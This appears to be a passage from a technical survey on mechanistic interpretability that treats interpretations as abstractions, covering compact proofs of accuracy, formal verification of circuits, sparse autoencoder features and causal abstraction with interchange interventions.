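A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. As with the disjunctions in the 2-SAT study, the simplified program does the task better than the network it describes.

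The team also used the finished description to study earlier stages of training. The network first memorised its training pairs, and its test accuracy jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The loss computed from the key frequencies alone began to fall thousands of passes before the jump, so the algorithm had been forming gradually. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated progress measures like this loss.

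### Which states count as equal

Palumbo and colleagues split the network into components that match the three steps above. Their α and γ are linear maps fitted to the training data, which rules out tricks such as taking reciprocals. The difficult part is comparing states after the angle sums, where the interpretation's state is ten numbers, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

The error bound ε for the two equivalence axioms is 1, the worst possible value, whether the ten numbers are left unrounded or rounded to one decimal place. Palumbo and colleagues therefore count two states as equal if they have the same downstream effects, both in the interpretation and in the network. The bound is then 0.000335, which corresponds to no failures on about 8,900 pairs, the number of pairs outside the training set.

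Both results are compatible with moderate errors in the ten numbers. With equal weights, each number can be off by 0.3 without changing the interpretation's answer, because the correct candidate is so far ahead of the others. Rounding is much stricter, since all ten numbers have to round correctly. If each did so independently 30% of the time, fewer than one pair in 100,000 would pass. The two values of ε, 1 and 0.000335, therefore don't show how far apart the states are.

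The choice of equality is also an abstraction. If q maps each state to its equivalence class, the test compares q(α(s)) with q(a) rather than α(s) with a. Rounding uses a q that divides the state space into small cubes. Equality by downstream effect merges all states that lead to the same answers, however different they are. Jenner pointed out that an α which maps every state to its eventual output makes the diagram commute without explaining anything. Here the same shortcut is possible through q, even if α is required to be linear.

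An interpretation that leaves out the frequency 52 still gives the right answer for every pair, since the correct candidate scores 4 and the next-highest scores 3.24. A test based on answers could easily miss the omission, but comparing all ten numbers would reveal it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their equality removes variation that has no effect on the answer, but limits how well the two equivalence axioms can validate internal behaviour. Reporting the size of the errors, as Nanda and colleagues do with explained variance, is more informative than either of the two values of ε.

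The bound treats the tested pairs as a sample from a large population, but this case is unusual because only about 3,800 other pairs exist. An analyst who ran those too would have a proof by exhaustion that the interpretation and the network agree.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs much shorter than checking every possible input. Their transformers, each with one attention head and no ReLU neurons, read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and each additional number multiplies that by 64. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, averaging 99.92% accuracy, and another 604 for sequences of other lengths.

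The networks find the largest number by attending to it and copying it. Attention to a number is about 3.4 times as strong as attention to the number just below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. A number's position and the direct path around the attention head hardly matter.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a computation C on the network's weights. The argument shows that C never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run is used as the length of the proof. Because the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken interpretation of the network can make the bound loose but not false.

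The interpretation shortens the computation in several ways.

- Attention forms a weighted average, so the analyst only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, it is enough, roughly speaking, that the network answers 50 on every sequence that combines 50 and 30 with copies of 10 or of 20.
- Numbers far below the largest get little attention, so the analyst can treat them as a group and assume the most harmful member.
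- The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. A single pattern, which is cheap to compute, can therefore replace most of the large table of scores.

The team created 102 proof strategies from such shortcuts. The table gives average bounds over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
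| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Moving from exhaustive checking to the proof with a 95.3% bound shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. Shorter proofs give looser bounds because they replace more of the network's actual behaviour with worst-case assumptions.

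The averaging trick recovers part of this loss. Suppose the network's margin of victory is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is z, so it is at least −1. Bounding the two parts separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because their minimums occur at different values of y. Interval analysis gives a loose bound on the copy-and-subtract program for the same reason. If the analyst first averages the second part over z, which gives −10y, and moves this average from the second part to the first, the y terms cancel. Only z remains, so the bound is −1.

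Gross and colleagues also found that better interpretations give better bounds at the same proof length. In networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern, proofs that relied on that pattern gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this connection to present compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is when it was obtained by any other method.

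### Why small errors add up

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a network with the most harmful values. In abstract interpretation terms, the unexplained parts stand for the set of all values they could take, and a sound bound must hold for every value in that set.

This takes a lot of computation when several parts have small errors. The table of attention scores is a product of four weight matrices and is very close to a single pattern, but computing it in full takes many operations. To avoid them, the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

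Such a gap can arise when the terms of a sum cancel. When four matrices of width 32 are multiplied together, each entry of the result is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If each matrix entry is randomly +1 or −1, the terms mostly cancel and the sum typically has a magnitude of about 181. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the magnitude is 32,768. To use the smaller figure, an analyst has to prove that the terms cancel in this particular network, and Gross and colleagues knew no way to do so without multiplying out the matrices.

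Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't compound across layers. If so, better interpretations alone won't solve the problem, because the errors stay small through a coincidence of the weights and not because of the algorithm. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would give up certainty.

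### A proof about modular addition

The networks that find a maximum have no ReLU neurons, which are often the hardest part of a network to explain. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons in their network produce the cosines and sines of a + b, but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how neurons do this in a related transformer that adds modulo 59 and attends equally to both inputs.

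Each neuron in this network works mainly with one frequency and has its own angle φ. Yip and colleagues noticed that the angle in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ. They also found that the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, in the same way that narrow strips approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

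where φ runs over a full circle. The right side is the cosine that the readout needs. The full output also contains a factor that depends on a − b, which is the same for all neurons of one frequency.

The team bounded the error of this approximation using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each strip. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, and doesn't require running all 59² pairs. It covers the nonlinear part of ReLU, |x|/2, because the rest, x/2, is linear and easy to describe separately. The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral.

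| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

Yip and colleagues count a bound below 100% as informative, but theirs is still 11 to 16 times the actual error because it adds up the errors of the strips as if none of them cancelled. In the trained network, strips that are too dense in one place partly compensate for strips that are too sparse in another, but the team found no efficient way to compute this effect. The bound also covers only one layer's result, so it does not establish how often the network answers correctly. Running all 3,481 pairs is an easy way to find that out, so the proof is useful for testing the explanation.

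### Guarantees for every input in a region

Compact proofs bound average accuracy over all inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about every input in a smaller region. They study circuits, which keep some of a network's components and fix the rest at constant values. If G is the full network and C the circuit, they require

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region.

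To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one network with a shared input and use an ordinary verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. Another of their guarantees keeps the input fixed and lets the omitted components take any values they could have on inputs from the region. It uses a set of activations where most ablations use a single vector, much as γ gives a set of concrete values in program analysis.

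Hadad and colleagues tested the method with α,β-CROWN on image networks standard in verification research. They report that even infinitesimal perturbations make circuits chosen by sampling disagree with the full network. Their algorithms certify larger regions but need a verification query each time they try to remove a component.

A search that removes components one at a time can also stop too early. In one of their examples, a circuit returns x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where ⊕ is "exclusive or". The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit always returns x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the answer, but removing both does not, so the search keeps two useless components.

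### Sampled and proved guarantees

The two kinds of guarantee differ in what they cover and how they treat the parts of a network that an interpretation does not explain.

| | Sampled check | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | those drawn from the test distribution | every input in a stated set |
| Result | failure rate below ε, with 95% confidence | a bound that always holds |
| Unexplained parts | keep their values, or take typical ones | take their worst possible values |
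| Main weakness | can miss rare failures | can be too loose to be useful |
| Number of runs needed | does not depend on the network's size | exhaustion needs one for every input; shorter proofs need an argument about the weights |

One counterexample refutes a claim that a network never does something, but a sample cannot prove the claim unless it includes every possible input. A low average error can hide a whole class of failures, as it did for the 2-SAT decision trees. Claims of impossibility therefore require proof, by checking every input, by bounding the activations or by reasoning from the weights.

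This point of logic doesn't guarantee that a useful proof exists, or that an analyst can state the property precisely enough to prove it.

The compact proofs also do not establish an impossibility claim for the whole task. The best of them covers 95.3% of sequences and leaves about 790,000 undecided, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Sampling gives a better estimate of average accuracy. If a network made 8 errors on 10,000 random sequences, an analyst could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 99.8%. Unlike sampling, the proofs provide certainty about the sequences they cover.

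Scale is the largest obstacle. The networks that find a maximum have about 8,300 weights, and language models have billions. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, still obtained formal bounds for small language models such as GPT-2 by verifying one layer at a time. For each layer, they bound how far it differs from the simpler, more readable network used to interpret it. An attack searches for activations where the difference is large, and a verifier proves an upper limit on it. The true worst case lies between the largest difference found and the proven limit. Both rise in GPT-2's later layers, so the growing mismatch is not just a result of loose bounds.

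These guarantees do not yet combine into one guarantee for the whole model. Current verifiers can't carry a set of permitted inputs through every layer of a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate set at each layer from the activations that altered versions of a sentence produce there. The bound for a layer holds throughout its set, but the set may not contain every state the earlier layers could produce.

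## Sparse autoencoder features as abstract states

Researchers wrote the programs for the 2-SAT and arithmetic transformers by hand, after closely studying small networks whose task was known. In language models, they more often search for features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activation vector at one point of a larger network as a short list of active features and then rebuilds the vector from that list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models.

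1. The encoder gives each feature a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.
2. A sparsity rule sets most scores to zero. A ReLU autoencoder replaces negative scores with zero, and a penalty during training keeps most scores from being positive. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K largest scores.
3. The decoder has one fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's remaining score and adds up the results.

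Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The set of features, called a dictionary, is usually much larger than the set of neurons, because researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons. One autoencoder for the language model Llama-3-8B has 131,072 features for 4,096 activations. Without the sparsity rule, an autoencoder of this size could copy its input, which would explain nothing. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that some reconstruction error always remains in practice under this rule.

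### The encoder as α and the decoder as γ

The encoder and the sparsity rule together have the form of an abstraction function. The decoder maps descriptions back to activations but, like γ in the 2-SAT study, returns a single vector.

A small average reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that later layers will respond to the reconstruction as they would to the original activation. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, and its autoencoder has two features, one along each axis, and keeps only the larger score. It encodes (1.0, 0.2) as "feature 1 at 1.0" and decodes that as (1.0, 0). If a later neuron tests whether the second coordinate is above 0.1, the original vector passes and the reconstruction fails, even though the reconstruction keeps 96% of the vector's squared length (1.00 of 1.04).

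If γ returns a single vector, abstracting a state and then concretising the result recovers the state only when the reconstruction is perfect. Encoding a reconstruction also may not return the same description, although it did in the 2-SAT study. For example, if the encoder computes ReLU(x − 0.1) and the decoder copies the result, 1.0 is reconstructed as 0.9, and encoding 0.9 gives 0.8.

A feature's encoder and decoder can also differ in meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions, with the encoder's reading from the network and the decoder's writing to it. They compared both with the model's vocabulary to find which input tokens activate a feature and which output tokens it makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features respond to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent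 group of output tokens, whereas more than half do in the last layer. A name based on the texts that activate a feature therefore describes the encoder, and may be wrong about what the decoder writes.

In Gemma-2, a family of Google models, only about a quarter of features passed the output test. That share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples. A feature that fails may still have a broader meaning or help direct attention.

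### Sets that contain the original state

An analyst who wants a sound concretisation can replace the decoder's single vector with a set, such as all activations with the same active features. In the example, this set consists of all vectors (x₁, x₂) with x₁ > 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂. It contains (1.0, 0.2) by construction, but it also contains (100, −50). Recording the score as well narrows the set to the vectors (1.0, x₂) with x₂ ≤ 1.0, but x₂ still has no lower bound.

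This concretisation divides activations into classes, as predicate abstraction does, but the classes can be very large and hard to compute with. If a Top-K autoencoder keeps 64 of 131,072 features, each of the other 131,008 adds constraints, because its score must be no higher than the score of each kept feature.

A second candidate is a ball around the reconstruction, with a radius equal to the worst reconstruction error. If the smaller coordinate never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude, the worst error is 0.2, and the ball around (1.0, 0) contains the original vector. A ball is easy to describe, but because it extends equally in all directions, it allows the first coordinate to be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, although the description fixes it at exactly 1.0.

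The ball is a poor description in high dimensions. Suppose a later neuron computes a weighted sum of 4,096 activations, with a weight vector of length 1. An error of length r can change the sum by up to r, and a sound analysis has to assume this worst case. An error in a random direction typically changes the sum by only about r/64, since 64 is the square root of 4,096.

The radius must also hold for every state, which a sample can't establish. If an analyst sets the radius to the largest error among 10,000 sampled activations, the next activation from the same source has at most a 1 in 10,001 chance of falling outside the ball.

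Intersecting the two sets, as in a reduced product, gives a more precise result than using either alone. In the example, if the description includes the score, the intersection contains only the vectors (1.0, x₂) with x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. This still doesn't determine whether the second coordinate is above 0.1, and no other sound concretisation could. The activations (1.0, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.05) have the same description, so any sound concretisation must contain both, but only the first has a second coordinate above 0.1. To distinguish them, the autoencoder would have to keep the second feature too.

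### A certificate for the reconstruction

Most researchers keep the single vector and measure how much it changes the network's behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn such measurements into a statistical guarantee. They replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, run the rest of the language model unchanged, and compare its next-token predictions with the originals.

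They measure loss in bits per token, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. To keep the loss bounded, they first average each prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, a uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits, and the losses of any two predictions differ by at most about the same amount, which they call Δ.

The argument also needs a pool of features, consisting of every feature that becomes active on separate calibration text. The bound then follows in three steps.

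1. The loss of the original model exceeds the loss after replacement by no more than the average gap between the two.
2. Removing all features outside the pool matters only when a new text needs one of them. If this happens with probability η, it changes the average loss by at most Δη.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far averages over N sampled texts are likely to be from the true averages, which adds a sampling margin.

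For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 samples, the terms are

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits,

in the order loss after replacement, gap, missing features and sampling margin. With 95% confidence, the original model's loss is below this figure. The corresponding bounds for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B are 8.28 and 7.72 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, and all three pass easily. They also give a stricter version that holds for every pool of the same size at once. This version needs 2,000 samples to pass on GPT-2 Small, about 3,000 on Gemma-2B and about 5,000 on Llama-3-8B.

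An analyst learns little about the loss itself from these bounds, because Llama's measured loss is 5.29 bits and a direct bound that ignores the autoencoder gives 5.50. But the certificate tests whether the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support any bound, and the results for different layers show how hard that test is to pass.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Loss after replacement | Same top prediction | Bound with unlimited samples | Below 16.97 bits? |
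|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 | no |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 | no |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 | no |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 | yes |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 | yes |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 | yes |

The size of the loss gap is more informative than whether the certificate passes. Layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction almost two-thirds of the time. Replacement nearly always raises the loss, so the first two terms of the bound sum to roughly the original loss plus twice the gap. If the pool missed nothing, a reconstruction could raise the loss by up to (16.97 − 5.29)/2 ≈ 5.8 bits per token and still pass. Layer 16's reconstruction raises it by 5.4 bits and fails only because 5% of inputs need a feature outside the pool.

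One of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's prompts implies that Mira, a violinist, is not completely silent on stage, and the model must supply the last word. Llama answers "silent". It still answers "silent" with the reconstruction at layer 24, but with the reconstruction at layer 12 it predicts an exclamation mark.

The early layers do badly partly because later ones amplify their errors. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the model forward from layers 4 and 8, the distortion grew sharply within one or two blocks, while from layer 24 onwards it hardly grew. GPT-2 Small shows much less difference between layers. Another possible cause is that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token, although the Llama autoencoders were trained to use 192. Keeping 128 at layer 30 cut the number of samples needed for the stricter certificate from about 5,000 to about 1,000.

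The guarantee assumes that the model, autoencoder and pool are fixed before the test, and that new texts come from the same distribution as the samples. The samples were 32-token extracts of English web text. The certificates still held when random tokens replaced 15% of the text, but not when the text was entirely random. They cover only average predictions. Reassigning the scores to the wrong features made the reconstructions much worse, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a dictionary without any readable features could be just as sensitive to this.

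### A Galois connection that reverses order

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a set-valued concretisation that does form a Galois connection. For a set A of activations, let f(A) be the list of features that are active on every member of A. For a list M of features, let g(M) be the set of all activations on which every feature in M is active, whatever the other features do. Then

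A ⊆ g(M) if and only if M ⊆ f(A),

because both sides mean that every feature in M is active on every member of A. The connection reverses order, since adding features to a list can only shrink the set it describes. It has the same form as the condition in program analysis if a longer list counts as more precise. Writing f(A) ⊑ M when f(A) contains every feature in M gives f(A) ⊑ M if and only if A ⊆ g(M), so f is α and g is γ.

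Here is an example with four words and three features.

| Word | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | on | on | off |
| cat | on | off | on |
| wolf | off | on | off |
| car | off | off | on |

The list for the set {dog, cat} is {1}, which describes exactly those two. Features 1 and 3 together single out "cat", although a person would probably find feature 3 confusing because it responds to both cats and cars. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a feature with several unrelated meanings can be an essential part of a precise description. The most precise list for "wolf" is {2}, which also describes "dog". A list can't record that feature 1 is off, so it is less precise here than the set of activations with exactly the same active features as "wolf".

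This construction comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that derives hierarchies from tables of objects and attributes. A formal concept is a set and a list that determine each other, such as {dog, cat} and {1}. The formal concepts of a table form a lattice, which has seven members in this example.

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) had already applied formal concept analysis to the neurons in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They give each neuron two attributes, one for activations above a threshold and one for the rest, so a description can state that a neuron is off, which would separate "wolf" from "dog". They first tested the table of activations and output weights without thresholds, by assigning each image to the nearest class. This matched the network's own classification on 99.9% of images for ResNet152V2, 94.5% for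 VGG16 and 57.5% for MobileNetV1. These figures don't apply to the on/off table, for which they found it difficult to choose good thresholds.

The geometry of the features limits which sets a list can describe. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the set described by any list is convex, apart from gaps where no data lie. Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU features can separate a concept from all other data if and only if no other data point lies inside or arbitrarily close to the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such features. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, other clusters surrounded the target cluster, so no single flat boundary could isolate it. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.405 with the best single feature and 0.887 with seven.

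In a real language model, features' active sets rarely matched the names people would give them. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens, looking for features that represent a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the feature with the smallest active set that covered at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "has a b near the start" would be a better name. A rule fitted to this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so testing on selected examples can make a name look more accurate than it is.

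The intersection of two features sometimes had a clear new meaning. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and both were active on words for adding, inserting and deleting. A simple rule described 31% of such intersections well, but others had no apparent meaning even though their features were often active together.

### Larger dictionaries and refinement

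Researchers train dictionaries of many sizes on the same activations, and these look like a family of abstractions ordered from coarse to fine. The best-known evidence is feature splitting, in which several specific features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. A feature for animals might split into separate features for dogs, cats and horses. Zhang and colleagues describe splitting as an approximate equation, in which the broad feature's set is the union of the specific features' sets, which hardly overlap. Heavy overlap would make many features active at once, which the sparsity rule discourages.

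Refinement is a stricter requirement, because the finer domain must still describe every set that the coarser one could. A list of active features can express "and" but not "or", so it can't describe "a dog, a cat or a horse". Allowing "or" solves this only if the specific features together cover exactly what the old animal feature covered. If the larger dictionary has no feature for wolves, for example, they miss some of those animals.

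Adding features to a ReLU autoencoder while keeping all the old ones refines the abstraction, because each feature is active or inactive regardless of the others. Zhang and colleagues note that separately trained dictionaries need not be nested. In a Top-K autoencoder, refinement can fail even if every old feature remains. Suppose the two-feature autoencoder from the earlier example gains a third feature along the diagonal, with direction (0.71, 0.71), and still keeps only the largest score.

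| Activation | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.6) | feature 1 at 1.0 | feature 3 at 1.13 |
| (0.6, 1.0) | feature 2 at 1.0 | feature 3 at 1.13 |
| Reconstruction error for each | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The larger dictionary reconstructs both activations more accurately but no longer distinguishes them. A lower reconstruction error is therefore not evidence of refinement.

A dictionary's size and error also do not determine which features it contains. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations perfectly with the same sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Two dictionaries of the same size may each make distinctions that the other lacks, in which case neither refines the other.

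### Feature absorption

Absorption breaks the hierarchy that splitting seems to produce. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for tokens starting with "s" and another for tokens starting with "st". Ideally both would be active on "stone". But the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the "s" direction to the decoder direction for "st" and leaving the "s" feature off. The reconstruction is unaffected, but the "s" feature is now inactive on some tokens that start with "s", despite its name. It is therefore unsound to infer from an inactive "s" feature that a token doesn't start with "s".

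David Chanin and colleagues named the effect and studied it with a first-letter task, which Zhang and colleagues reused. In one Top-K dictionary with about 4,000 features, 40 of them active at a time, the "s" feature failed to activate on 682 tokens starting with "s". Of these, 306 activated a feature for "st" instead. The "st" feature also activated on "estanding", so its tokens were not a subset of those starting with "s". For 99.99% of absorbing features across the autoencoders, the set of tokens that activated the feature neither contained the letter feature's set nor lay inside it. About half of the absorbing features' tokens started with a different letter.

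How often absorption occurs depends on how many features are allowed to be active. Raising this limit increased the probability that the broad feature was active when the specific one was, from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99, but at the upper end the broad features covered too many unrelated tokens. Zhang and colleagues also compared 58,104 pairs of nested categories, such as tokens starting with "tw" and tokens starting with "t". The corresponding features were strictly nested in the same order in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39% the two categories shared a feature, and in 29% the features' sets were not nested. For instance, "tw" fell under the feature for "w", which responds to a "w" near the start and covers fewer tokens than the feature for "t".

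Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, have a single dictionary that contains several smaller ones, such as its first 1,000 features and its first 4,000. During training, each has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The description from a smaller dictionary is the first part of the description from a larger one, so an analyst can recover it by ignoring the rest. Each larger dictionary therefore refines the smaller ones, which training them separately doesn't ensure.

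The design also discourages absorption. If "s" is among the first 1,000 features and "st" is not, the smallest dictionary must reconstruct "stone" without "st", so training favors keeping "s" active. But two features in the smallest dictionary can still absorb each other, and although the dictionaries are nested, a later feature's set need not lie inside an earlier one's.

### Features from untrained networks

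An autoencoder can find features that look interpretable even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the resulting features automatically. In this kind of scoring, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and the score depends on how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

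A random transformer still passes on information about its input, which makes this result less surprising. Each token enters as its own vector, and random layers can transform that vector without erasing the token's identity. A feature can therefore respond to one word and get a clear description even though the network does nothing useful with it. This may also explain why X's clusters from untrained transformers scored so well. A high score is evidence that the name describes the encoder's inputs, but not that the network computes with the feature.

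*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the experiment by keeping the trained network and randomising parts of the autoencoder. These random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The scores were also close for predicting properties of the text from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On synthetic data, trained autoencoders recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features.

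Both studies criticize autoencoders and the measures used to judge them, so neither proves that trained networks lack meaningful features. One response is to set stricter criteria, and Zhang and colleagues cite the random-transformer result as a reason to specify exactly which inputs a feature should cover. Another is to test what features do. Liu and Deng switched off individual features whose decoder directions pointed to a coherent group of tokens, and measured how much the model's score for the top token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparison feature. This kind of test answers the objection only if features from a random network fail it.

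Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate separates trained networks from random ones, but for a trivial reason. The certificate is an upper bound on the original model's loss. A random transformer predicts no better than a uniform guess, so any valid bound on its loss must be at least the loss of a uniform guess.

### Features as case distinctions

A feature can be useful to an analyst even if the network doesn't compute with it. Suppose a layer represents the words "is", "are", "was" and "were" by two directions, one for tense and one for number. An autoencoder could find two features, "past" and "plural", or four features, one for each word. The sparsity rule may favour the four features, because only one is ever active at a time, whereas "were" needs both "past" and "plural", even though the network uses only two directions.

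The four features are still a valid way to split the problem into cases. If a later neuron responds only to tense, an analyst can check that it responds the same way to "was" and "were" and differently to "is" and "are". Verifiers also split inputs into cases, which doesn't imply that the network makes the same split. The conclusion is reliable if the network responds the same way to all the states within each case, which the analyst has to check separately. At the extreme, a dictionary with one feature for each input in a dataset would describe that dataset perfectly without simplifying it.

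Case distinctions are less useful for predicting behaviour on new inputs. For a verb form outside the four, an analyst can predict the later neuron's response from the account based on tense and number, but not from the one based on four words. An analyst who mistakes the cases for the network's own variables may therefore be wrong about how the network will generalise.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provide evidence that these models use the circle as a single unit for arithmetic with days. Zhang and colleagues found separate features for individual weekdays in Gemma-2-2B. Seven such features would distinguish the days, and a table with 49 entries could give the result of adding 0 to 6 days to each one. On the circle, a single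 rule replaces the table, because adding a day is always the same rotation.

The network's own units may also be harder to understand than the cases. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith argues that a network could compute entirely with the kind of linear directions autoencoders look for, even if most of them matched no concept people have. A dictionary that recovered those directions exactly would describe the computation faithfully, but people might not be able to name its features.

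## Causal abstraction and the choice among interpretations

An analyst can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. Causal abstraction turns such experiments into a definition, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave precise definitions of abstraction between causal models in 2019. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) and propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

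### Interventions on two levels

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each one that computes its value from the others. Neural networks and algorithms both have this form. An intervention sets some variables to fixed values, overriding their rules, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

Here is a network that adds three non-negative whole numbers x, y and z:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 2y), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(z), output = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + h₃.

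The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y and then returns S + z. A map τ, which corresponds to α, translates network states into algorithm states. It copies the inputs and the output and sets S to ½(h₁ + h₂).

Causal abstraction also requires a mapping from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Setting h₁ to 14 and h₂ to 4 corresponds to setting S to 9, but setting only h₁ to 14 corresponds to no intervention on the algorithm, because S still depends on h₂.

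Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, restate Beckers and Halpern's definitions for neural networks:

- An algorithm is a **τ-abstraction** of a network if τ reaches every state of the algorithm and each permitted intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. The τ-abstraction is strong if it permits every intervention on the algorithm.
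- An algorithm is a **constructive abstraction** if it is a strong τ-abstraction and τ reads each variable from its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, but some neurons may belong to none. In the example, S has the group {h₁, h₂}, and h₃ belongs to no group.

Geiger and colleagues write the matching condition as an equation. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) its counterpart in the algorithm, and let N(i) and A(ω(i)) be the complete states that result. Then

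τ(N(i)) = A(ω(i)).

If interventions may set only the inputs, this condition means that the two computations agree at every stage of an ordinary run, which is Palumbo and colleagues' prefix equivalence without errors. Interventions on inner variables also create states that no ordinary run produces, and the algorithm has to predict what the network does from those states.

### Swapping activations between runs

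In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on a base input but replaces some activations with those the network produces on a source input. The analyst then makes the same swap on the matching variable in the algorithm. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the adding network behaves as follows.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 14 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
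| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 14 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Base, with only h₁ from the source | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10.5 |

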